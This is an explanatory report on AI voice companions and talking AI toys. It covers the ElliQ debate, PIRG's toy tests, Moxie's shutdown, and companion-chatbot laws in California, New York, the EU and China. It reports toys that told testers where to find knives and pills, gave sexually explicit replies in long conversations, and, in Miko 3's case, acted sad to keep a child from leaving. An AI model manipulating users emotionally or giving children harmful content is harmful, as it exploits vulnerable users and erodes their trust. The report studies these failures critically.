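The robot ethicists Amanda and Noel Sharkey object to this kind of exchange in a 2020 paper quoted by the Altamont Enterprise. They argue that a robot that seems to understand and care creates an illusion, and that people may trust it with things it can't do. In their view, deception is "wrong when it leads to harmful impacts on individuals and society", even if the intentions are good. They are especially concerned about people with dementia, and about families who visit less because they think the robot is meeting a relative's social needs.

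Defenders of these devices can reply that users know that ElliQ is a machine and choose to keep it. It looks like a lamp and, according to WAMC, many of its jokes are about being a robot. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which people formed relationships with artificial agents without believing they were human. Defenders can also argue that it would be patronising to take such a comfort away from a competent adult for her own good.

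But a person can know that ElliQ is a robot and still be wrong about what goes on inside it. Solveig is partly right, since the software estimates the user's mood, but estimating that someone is sad isn't the same as being concerned about them. Some users will understand the difference and enjoy the conversation anyway, as people enjoy a novel. In their case the reply is convincing, and by the Sharkeys' standard nothing is wrong unless harm follows. Researchers could test for the harm they fear most by counting visits and calls from relatives for a year or two, in homes with and without a companion.

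An older man who turns down a weekly visitor because he prefers the robot has made a more meaningful choice than one whose agency offers only the robot. An appeal to choice also doesn't cover users with dementia who no longer remember that the voice comes from a machine.

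## Talking AI toys and voice chat for children

A child who can't yet read or spell can't use a typed chatbot alone, but companies now sell soft toys and small robots that let a three-year-old talk to a large language model. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested several AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that checks the toy market every year. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, they point out that an AI toy may be one of the first ways a young child gets information from the internet.

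### How an AI toy works

Internet-connected talking dolls are older than today's chatbots. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, recorded a child's speech while the child held down the doll's belt buckle, sent the recording to a server and played the best match from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. An AI toy generates a new reply each time, so nobody at the company has read it before the child hears it.

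The toy usually contains little more than a microphone, a speaker, a battery and a wireless connection. It sends the child's speech to remote servers, which run the same kind of chain as ChatGPT's first voice mode, so the language model doesn't receive the child's tone of voice. The model receives a character prompt, a set of instructions about who the toy is and how it should talk to children. Parents who buy a toy from Curio can add the child's age and interests, and some instructions of their own. A speech synthesiser then speaks the model's reply in a child-friendly voice.

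Talking toys differ in when they listen. The Kumma bear, from the Singapore company FoloToy, records only while the child presses a button in its paw. The Miko 3 robot waits for "Hey Miko" and keeps recording for ten seconds after the child stops speaking. Curio's stuffed rocket, Grok (no relation to the xAI model), records everything nearby whenever it is on. It surprised testers by joining their conversations, once to comment on another toy.

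These recordings are sensitive because they can be used to clone a voice, and one expert cited by Murray and colleagues says three seconds of speech are enough. Curio says it promptly deletes the audio and keeps transcripts for 90 days. Miko says it may store biometric data, such as face scans, for up to three years.

### What the toys told PIRG's testers

Murray and colleagues bought four toys. They asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and brought up sex, drugs, violence and religion. If a toy had an age setting, they generally set it to five.

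| Toy | Price | Maker's age range | Dangerous objects it helped to find | Conversations of ten minutes or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, Curio | $99 | 3–12 | plastic bags | kept to its limits |
| Miko 3, Miko | $199 | 5–10 | plastic bags, matches | rarely remembered earlier prompts |
| Kumma, FoloToy | $99 | none given | knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | became sexually explicit |
| Robot MINI, Little Learners | $97 | none given | not tested | couldn't stay online |

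Early in a conversation, the three working toys mostly avoided questions about sex and drugs or referred the tester to an adult, though Kumma tended to give some information first. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose another model. When it ran on a model from the French company Mistral, Kumma warned that matches were for grown-ups, then explained how to light one and advised blowing it out "like a birthday candle".

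The toys differed more in longer conversations, which lasted from ten minutes to an hour. Kumma, running on GPT-4o, took up a sexual term that a tester had mentioned, explained it and asked what the tester would enjoy. In other long conversations it described sexual practices in detail and raised scenarios that nobody had asked about. Grok still refused to discuss weapons, even in a story about Norse warriors. Miko 3, in its ordinary mode, forgot a tester's favourite colour by the next prompt. This made it a duller companion but possibly a safer one, because it had little opportunity to drift.

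Miko 3 also sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and began talking about the game. The error, which typing would have avoided, happened to several testers, including when the age was set to five.

The testers were adults who deliberately tested the toys' limits, and Murray and colleagues think a child is unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. The toys' answers also varied between attempts. The tests therefore show what a toy can say, but not how often children hear it. They are still good evidence that Kumma's safeguards were inadequate, since a child can repeat a word learned from an older sibling without knowing what it means.

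### When the child wants to stop

The testers also told the toys that they had to leave. Sometimes the toys simply said goodbye, and Kumma replied that it would be there whenever the user wanted to talk. Grok sometimes suggested doing something fun together instead. When a tester asked Miko 3, "Can I go now?", the face on its screen looked scared and the robot rocked back and forth. It replied, "I would feel very sad if you went away" when asked how it would feel if the tester left.

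When a tester told Miko 3 about wanting to play with friends, the robot showed a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether Miko had designed this to hold a child's attention, and it may have been another failure to understand speech. The robot's rewards are more clearly deliberate. It gives children "gems" for each day they play, and some of the activities it suggests require a $14.99 monthly subscription.

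A five-year-old is less able than most adults to disregard a faked feeling, so the toy's sad goodbye is manipulative whether or not anyone at the company wrote it. But the tests didn't measure whether it keeps children playing longer. Researchers could find out by randomly choosing each day whether the same toy says a neutral or a sad goodbye, and timing how long children go on playing.

Parents had few ways to limit use. The time limits that Miko sold with its subscription covered part of its phone app but not the Miko 3 robot. The app reported 19 minutes of use for a week in which the testers had used the robot for more than an hour. None of the toys alerted parents when a conversation turned to a worrying subject, a feature that OpenAI says GPT-Live has for linked teenage accounts.

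### How FoloToy and OpenAI responded

OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it doesn't permit anyone under 13 to use its models. It said its rules require other companies to keep minors safe and that it offers them tools to detect harmful content. Murray and colleagues asked why, in that case, OpenAI lets companies build its models into toys for young children.

After PIRG published its results, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Combs (2025) reported that FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys and changed Kumma after an internal safety audit.

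The changes seem to have helped. When PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two other toys failed. The $120 GoLabs AI Panda gave testers a ten-point list of places to find knives. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a detailed review in December 2025. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

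NBC News found a similar weakness in the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat. Its reporters easily got the toy to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*.

Kumma's improvement is evidence that a company can fix these failures when it has to. But parents can't see which toys have adequate safeguards, and a maker can change a toy's model or prompt after parents have bought it.

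### Talk and pretend play

The University of Cambridge's AI in the Early Years project studied whether AI toys are good company for small children, a question that better filters wouldn't settle. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes the project as the first systematic study of how such toys may influence development up to the age of five. Over a year, the researchers observed children with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio that the children had not used before. They also ran an online survey and held focus groups with early-years educators, according to Christ's College, Cambridge. Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns* reports that the children were three to five years old and that Gabbo used a chatbot from OpenAI.

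Dezeen (2026) reports that the talking AI toy Gabbo repeatedly got in the way of social and pretend play and responded poorly to emotion, such as when a five-year-old told it "I love you". The Cambridge researchers also found that such toys can misunderstand children.

Talking toys may respond poorly to pretend play partly because they rely on speech recognition. A child who holds out an empty cup and waits for the toy to drink has said nothing for the toy to transcribe. With an ordinary teddy bear, the child plays both parts. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) describes a good toy as 90 per cent child and 10 per cent toy. A talking toy that answers at the wrong moment interrupts the child's game.

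The strongest argument for AI toys is that they may help with language. A toy can keep answering questions on the same subject for as long as a child asks them. The Cambridge researchers accept that AI toys could support language and communication, according to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026). Murray and colleagues cite a study in which talking with a chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. But those pupils were older and learning in class, and researchers in the field recommend systems built for a particular educational purpose over the general-purpose chatbots in today's toys. To support the claim for toys, a trial would have to compare children's vocabulary after some months with an AI toy against that of children who spent the time with a parent, an audiobook or an ordinary toy.

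The Cambridge observations can't show the effects of longer use, because they recorded children's first encounters with one toy. Some of the awkwardness might fade as a child learns what Gabbo can do. Longer use also brings a risk that Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association raised in testimony to the US Senate, quoted by Murray and colleagues. He warned that bots could interfere with the bonds between young children and their caregivers, with consequences that are "unknown, but likely damaging". No experiment on toys supports "likely damaging" as firmly as "unknown".

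### The closure of Moxie

The most striking signs of attachment came when Embodied, a Californian start-up, failed. In 2020 it had launched Moxie, a robot for children aged roughly six to nine. Embodied said Moxie would promote social, emotional and cognitive development through play, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. The robot cost $799 and had a large face that kept eye contact, and some families used it to help autistic children practise communication, as AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* explains.

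In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. Its Moxie robots depended on remote servers, so the company expected them to stop working within days. The Latin Times reported that Embodied offered refunds only to people who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days, and that the robots might work again if the company returned. Embodied promised parents a guide to telling their children (Jacobs, 2024, *Sorry, kid, your robot friend is about to die*).

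Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes several videos that families posted online of children crying as their parents tried to explain why Moxie would no longer talk to them. One father wrote that, to a child, this "feels like a death of a family member".

These reactions are better evidence of attachment than questionnaire answers, and they suggest that at least some children would have missed Moxie in particular. But parents chose which moments to film and post, so the videos can't show how many children were upset or for how long. Children also grieve for lost teddy bears, and the videos don't show whether losing Moxie was any different. Moxie also had a face and a body that moved, so its voice was only part of its appeal.

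The closure shows a kind of loss that ordinary toys don't cause. A worn-out bear stays the same character for as long as the child wants, whereas Moxie was about to stop answering while still in the room, for financial reasons that a six-year-old can hardly understand. AppleInsider concludes that AI should run on the device itself. A toy built that way could keep working after its maker shut down, though a model small enough to fit inside it might hold a poorer conversation.

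### Teenagers and the voice switch

Teenagers can type, so they can choose whether to talk or type to an AI. Surveys that ask only whether they use AI don't measure how many use voice. The Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media reports that 70 per cent of US teens use AI for schoolwork, but that figure doesn't separate talking from typing. Voice also probably matters less for schoolwork than it does in a companion app.

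Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can remove voice mode from the teenager's account. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* lists this among several optional settings, including quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and the option to turn off its memory. According to The Decoder, teenagers can't change the settings, and parents are notified if someone unlinks the accounts.

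The benefit of letting parents switch off ChatGPT's voice mode is uncertain. In the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, voice led people to use ChatGPT for longer but did not make them significantly more dependent on it. If teenagers react in the same way, turning voice off would shorten their conversations but do little to prevent dependence. The trial wasn't designed to study teenagers, so they may react differently.

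The best setting depends on what worries the parent. Quiet hours deal more directly with conversations that last into the night, while turning off memory makes it harder for a romantic character to continue from one day to the next. These controls apply only to ChatGPT and don't affect a companion app or a toy, even one that runs on an OpenAI model.

### Which findings apply to adults

PIRG found in both years that toys' filters weakened in long conversations. This weakness comes from the software and probably affects adult users too. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

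Most of the other findings depend on the user being a child. Telling a four-year-old where to find knives is dangerous, but an adult has no use for the information, so a toy's failure on that test can't show whether the same model would harm adults. A toy that is bad at conversation and pretend play might affect how a small child learns them, whereas adults already know how to do both. Adults can also look up what a chatbot is, compare it with others or cancel the subscription, while a child usually had no say in buying the toy and can't read its terms.

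Children's reactions to Moxie's closure are hard to compare with adults' reactions to losing a chatbot voice. The adults who protested when OpenAI tried to withdraw Standard Voice Mode understood what a company was and could organise a campaign. Their protest and a child's tears may both involve attachment, but one can't be used to estimate the strength of the other.

### Bans and withdrawals from sale

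California has gone furthest in restricting these toys. Senate Bill 867, by Senator Steve Padilla, would impose a four-year moratorium on making and selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, according to his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*. An earlier version covered everyone under 18. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the organisation Children Now sponsored the bill, and the state's retailers' association and the Civil Justice Association of California opposed it. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1 on 31 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867*.

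GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 867* (2026) confirms that the governor signed the bill into law on 10 September. The ban lasts until 1 January 2031, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), which implies that it begins on 1 January 2027.

Supporters want the pause because the toys went on sale before anyone had shown they were safe. The PIRG tests support that argument well. An analysis for the California State Assembly also cites the death of the 14-year-old in Florida who had used a Character.AI chatbot. That case is weaker support because it involved an older child, a different product and a romantic relationship, so it doesn't show how talking toys affect toddlers. Kumma's improvement is an argument against the pause because it suggests that the state could have required toys to pass a test instead of banning them all. The Cambridge researchers favour tighter regulation and safety marks,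 which would let parents tell tested toys from untested ones.

On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests show they are safe. They had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's US site, Daily Voice reports. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but elsewhere gave its age range as 16 to 18, and some advertised toys that could copy a relative's voice.

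By 2 December, Amazon had removed most AI toys aimed at children, according to the campaign group Fairplay. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the removed brands included Miko, Curio and Alilo. Amazon says sellers now need its approval in advance and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements, but Fairplay says it is unclear how approval will work. Walmart and Macy's have also stopped selling such toys, according to *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026), but eBay had not done so by 2 December.

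None of these measures removes the toys that families already own, although the campaigners asked Amazon and eBay to warn buyers and offer refunds. They also don't cover phones. A parent who keeps a four-year-old amused with ChatGPT's voice mode gives the child much the same access to a chatbot as a talking bear would.

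## How companion-chatbot laws treat speech

Laws on companion chatbots are broader than the measures on toys because they cover phone apps and adult users. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. China's national measures followed on 15 July 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The European Union has no separate law on companions, but its AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk, covers them.

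All four sets of rules let adults talk to a companion chatbot for as long as they like. They mainly require companies to disclose that it is an AI system, and all but the EU's also set out what to do when a user is suicidal. Only the EU has stricter rules for inferring people's moods from their voices than from their words.

### California's exemption for simple voice assistants

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. This definition depends on what a system can do, not on why someone uses it. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but many people use ChatGPT for both spreadsheets and companionship. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of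 Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may remain unsure whether the law covers their general-purpose chatbots.

Some voice assistants are also exempt. The product must be a stand-alone device that works as a speaker and responds to voice commands, which rules out phone apps. It must not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce responses that are likely to stir the user's emotions. A kitchen speaker that sets timers and reads out the weather would qualify. ElliQ, the companion robot for older people, almost certainly wouldn't, because it remembers its owner's habits and asks how she slept.

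The law firm ZwillGen concludes that SB 243 applies to any system capable of meeting a user's social or emotional needs. If so, the law could cover an ordinary smart speaker after a software update that replaces its set commands with a model that stores details about its owner and gives sympathetic replies.

The operator, the company that makes the chatbot available, must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion is human. The law doesn't specify whether the notice must be spoken or written. An expressive voice could make the duty apply where text would not. This matters most when a companion phones someone unexpectedly, because a person who opens a companion app usually knows it is a chatbot.

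An operator that knows a user is a minor must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI system. It must also remind the minor of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. The final law does not require these reminders for adults. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* describes an earlier version that required operators to remind users periodically and carry out regular audits. The final law dropped the audits.

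SB 243's suicide rules protect users of any age. An operator can't let a companion chatbot talk to anyone unless the operator has a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Google says Gemini referred Jonathan Gavalas to a hotline many times, but referrals alone would not satisfy SB 243, which came into force after his death.

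The duty to refer a user to crisis services clearly applies when she says she wants to die. It is less clear whether it applies when she sobs but insists she is fine, because the law doesn't specify whether tone of voice can "express" suicidal thoughts. A chained system would also miss the sobbing, because its language model receives only a transcript of her words.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

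### New York's three-hour notice

New York requires a notice when an interaction with an AI companion begins, and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice is not required more than once a day. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires the notice to state "either verbally or in writing" that the user is not communicating with a human. The company can therefore display the notice on the screen even during a spoken conversation. A written notice must still be clear and conspicuous, and a line of text on a phone in someone's pocket is probably neither.

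The law doesn't specify when one interaction ends and another begins, as Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours in the morning, two in the afternoon and two at night might get only one notice in six hours of conversation. If the three calls counted as one continuing interaction, they would get at least one more.

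New York's definitions don't distinguish between voice and text the way EU law does. According to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the definitions describe how AI can interpret text through sentiment analysis and audio through "voice emotion AI". The exclusions JD Supra lists cover systems for customer service, office work and technical help, but none corresponds to California's exemption for smart speakers.

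Operators must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Users can't sue under the New York law. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

### Tone of voice under the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, which can include the sound of her voice but not the text she types. Inferring emotions from written text is an example of what falls outside the ban on emotion recognition, according to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the law firm CMS's summary of the European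 Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

If a user tells a companion "I can't do this any more" in a trembling voice, a system that infers despair from the tremor is probably doing emotion recognition in the legal sense, but one that infers it from a transcript of her speech probably is not. A speech-to-speech model receives the words and the tremor together, so even its developer may struggle to show which of them led to a gentler reply.

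The definition also depends on the system's purpose. A company that advertises emotion detection will find it hard to deny that this is the purpose. The purpose is less clear for a general speech model that has learned to answer a quiet voice quietly. The Act's preamble excludes the mere detection of a raised voice or whispering, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. But companies can't escape the rules by calling an emotion something else. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) make clear that inferring an "angry attitude" is no different from inferring an "angry emotion".

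Where a company uses emotion recognition determines whether it is legal.

| Source of the inference | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, at work or in education | banned, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| Voice, elsewhere | the company must tell the person | 2 August 2026 |
| Voice, elsewhere | requirements for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Typed words alone | not emotion recognition | – |

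The EU AI Act's ban on emotion detection covers only workplaces and educational institutions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. A call centre can therefore use software to track anger in a customer's voice, but generally can't use it to track the emotions of the employee who takes the call. CMS also lists an online language course as a setting where emotion detection remains legal.

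High-risk systems must meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to apply to emotion recognition from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. During the 16-month delay, a companion app has to tell users that it is analysing their emotions but doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements.

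People can control what they say more easily than how they sound. This is a reason to regulate voice more strictly than text, even though words indicated loneliness better than voice did in Khandode and colleagues' tests.

### The EU's rules on disclosure and manipulation

The duty to disclose that a companion is an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it.

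The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how this duty applies to speech. They aren't binding, but national authorities will probably follow them. For voice systems, the Commission recommends an explicit spoken statement at the beginning, with reminders in longer conversations where appropriate. A distinctive tone or chime isn't enough by itself, and neither is an inaudible watermark such as GPT-Live's.

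A company can omit the notice if it is obvious that the user is talking to an AI, but the Commission interprets this exception narrowly. A human-sounding voice makes the exception harder to use, and an app open to the general public, including children and older people, can't rely on it if it is less obvious to them that they are talking to an AI. This is stricter than California's rule, which requires operators to notify adults only if a reasonable person would be misled.

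One notice that the user is talking to an AI is enough in most situations. The Commission expects that periodic reminders will probably be necessary where people may become emotionally attached, such as with AI companions, but it doesn't say how often. The companion must also disclose that it is an AI if the user asks or seems confused about it.

The AI Act separately bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. ThePrint reports an example from the Commission's guidance of a service that manipulates users into making substantial financial commitments. A companion chatbot that fakes a catch in its voice to stop a user cancelling a cheap subscription is manipulative, but the harm may be too small for the ban to apply. The ban is much more likely to apply if the same trick persuades the user to hand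 over their savings.

The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't listed. It might count as a social situation, but the Act's examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

### China's final measures and the earlier draft

China's measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, whether in text, speech or video. They exclude services such as customer support and work assistants if these don't involve such interaction. China also goes further than the other three on dependence. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers may not pander to users in a way that induces emotional dependence and damages their real relationships.

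The final text changes the December 2025 draft, published in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), in several ways that matter for speech.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long use | after two hours, a pop-up or similar reminder to pause | every two hours, a reminder to watch the time, by dialogue or pop-up |
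| Leaving | the service must stop when asked by button or keyword | voice control added, and the service can't prolong the conversation to obstruct the user |
| Suicidal user | a human takes over the conversation | the provider intervenes, for instance by offering help |
| Older users | no imitation of their relatives | no such ban |
| Fines | none specified | up to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, if a life or someone's health is harmed |

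The final text allows the companion to say the reminder aloud, but it also weakens the message from telling users to stop to reminding them of the time. Latham & Watkins' summary of the measures, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), lists the two-hour reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. In City-Yuwa's translation, the reminder applies to everyone, and users who seem dependent must also get a conspicuous reminder that an AI system is producing the content.

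The rule on leaving is particularly relevant to spoken companions. Under it, a user who says "stop" can expect the service to stop promptly. Miko 3's displays of sadness when a user leaves would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

Both the draft and the final text require the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact in an emergency. The draft required older users and minors to name one when they registered, while the final text requires providers to collect this information from users generally. This may work badly for the loneliest users, who may have nobody to name. Without the draft's human takeover, such a person could keep talking to the software during a crisis.

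For older users, providers must give guidance on healthy use, display the risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. The final measures omit a proposed ban on imitating older users' relatives, which would have covered AI calls in a daughter's cloned voice. They ban virtual relatives and partners only for minors.

### A two-hour conversation under each law

A 45-year-old woman who lives alone might talk to a companion app on her phone from eight until just after ten, knowing that it is an AI system. The app's voice softens when hers begins to shake.

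| Place | Notice at the start | Reminder after two hours | Rule on reacting to her tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | probably none | none | none specific to voice |
| New York | yes, spoken or written | none | none specific to voice |
| EU | yes, normally spoken | probably necessary, but at no fixed time | the company must tell her if the app infers her emotions |
| China | yes | yes, about the time | none specific to voice in the measures |

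In New York, the user might not get an opening notice if she had already received one that day, and the next would be due at eleven. In China, the reminder would arrive just as she finished. Neither reminder would interrupt someone who talked for an hour and three-quarters every night.

If a user told a companion chatbot that she wanted to kill herself, an operator in California or New York would have to refer her to a crisis service. A Chinese provider would have to intervene and call her emergency contact. The EU AI Act has no equivalent protocol for companion chatbots, although other European or national laws may apply.

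If a user cries but says nothing alarming, the American duties might not apply. In China, a provider that notices extreme mood swings must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. An app that adapts to tone of voice would be better able to detect those swings, but that ability also makes it an emotion recognition system under EU law, which gives its developer more duties.

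If the woman were 75, the Chinese duties towards older users would apply, and the EU's ban on exploiting people's age might protect her if the app did serious harm. New York would require the same notice at either age.

### Whether reminders reduce dependence

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York lawmaker Bores says people can know that a companion is an AI system and still start to treat it like a human. He hopes the reminder will interrupt their growing emotional attachment.

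This is a reason to try reminders, but there is little direct evidence that they work. Correcting the false belief that a chatbot is human will probably do little for most users, because people can respond socially even to voices they know are synthetic. Participants in the four-week trial of ChatGPT knew they were using an AI, yet heavier use was still associated with greater dependence.

A reminder could help someone with dementia who has forgotten that the voice belongs to a machine, or someone who is losing track of what is real. In the Gavalas case, Gemini's reminders didn't end the story, which is discouraging, but one case can't show what would have happened without them.

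A reminder could still interrupt users and prompt them to stop. However, with New York's timing, few people will hear a second one, since even the engaging-voice group in the ChatGPT trial averaged less than three hours of use in the whole month. The second notice is aimed at extremely heavy users, who may well be most at risk, but it misses people who become dependent through short daily conversations.

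Reminders could also do harm. Someone who has just confided that she has nobody else might take "you are not communicating with a human" as a rejection, especially if the companion says it in the voice she trusts. This is plausible because changes to established companions have distressed users, though a scheduled notice is a much smaller change. A reminder on a fixed schedule could also arrive while she is talking about her husband's death. Speech makes bad timing worse because she can't ignore a spoken interruption as she could a line of text.

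People may also stop noticing a warning they hear every day. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and advises companies to adapt notices to the context.

Researchers could test this in California, where operators don't have to remind adults repeatedly. They could randomly assign users of a voice companion to get no reminders, reminders in the companion's voice or reminders in a different voice. They would then measure distress right after each reminder and dependence some months later. Researchers can't answer the question with the reports that California will collect from 2027, because those count crisis referrals and don't measure how users fare.

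### Objections from industry and from advocates

An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed SB 243, while the American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch and Common Sense Media supported an earlier version, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed the bill at an earlier stage.

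The complaint that it's unclear which chatbots count as companions is reasonable, because a company that sells a general voice assistant can't easily tell when helpful conversation becomes a sustained relationship. But a narrower definition that covered only products sold as companions would leave out people who gradually start confiding in a general-purpose chatbot.

Others object to the cost. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, warned that the Chinese draft could impose significant burdens on companies. Geopolitechs, in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, expected it to be especially difficult for start-ups that make companions or AI toys. The final measures removed the human takeover requirement, which would probably have been among the most expensive because it requires trained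 staff at all hours.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Digital Omnibus postponed the problem without fixing it. The objection has some force for voice companions, because a small developer could avoid the high-risk requirements by making its app ignore tone of voice. That would protect users' privacy but make the app less able to detect distress.

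Advocates of stricter rules can point out that the American laws do little for lonely adults. California requires repeated reminders only for minors, and a later bill described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee also focuses on minors. New York requires reminders for adults, but its law doesn't let them sue companies that don't comply.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise China's measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose also considering users' mental state. This could extend special protection to the woman of 45, whom the rules for minors and older people leave out. But providers would first have to identify such users, and software like the kind Khandode and colleagues tested would miss many lonely people and flag many who were content.
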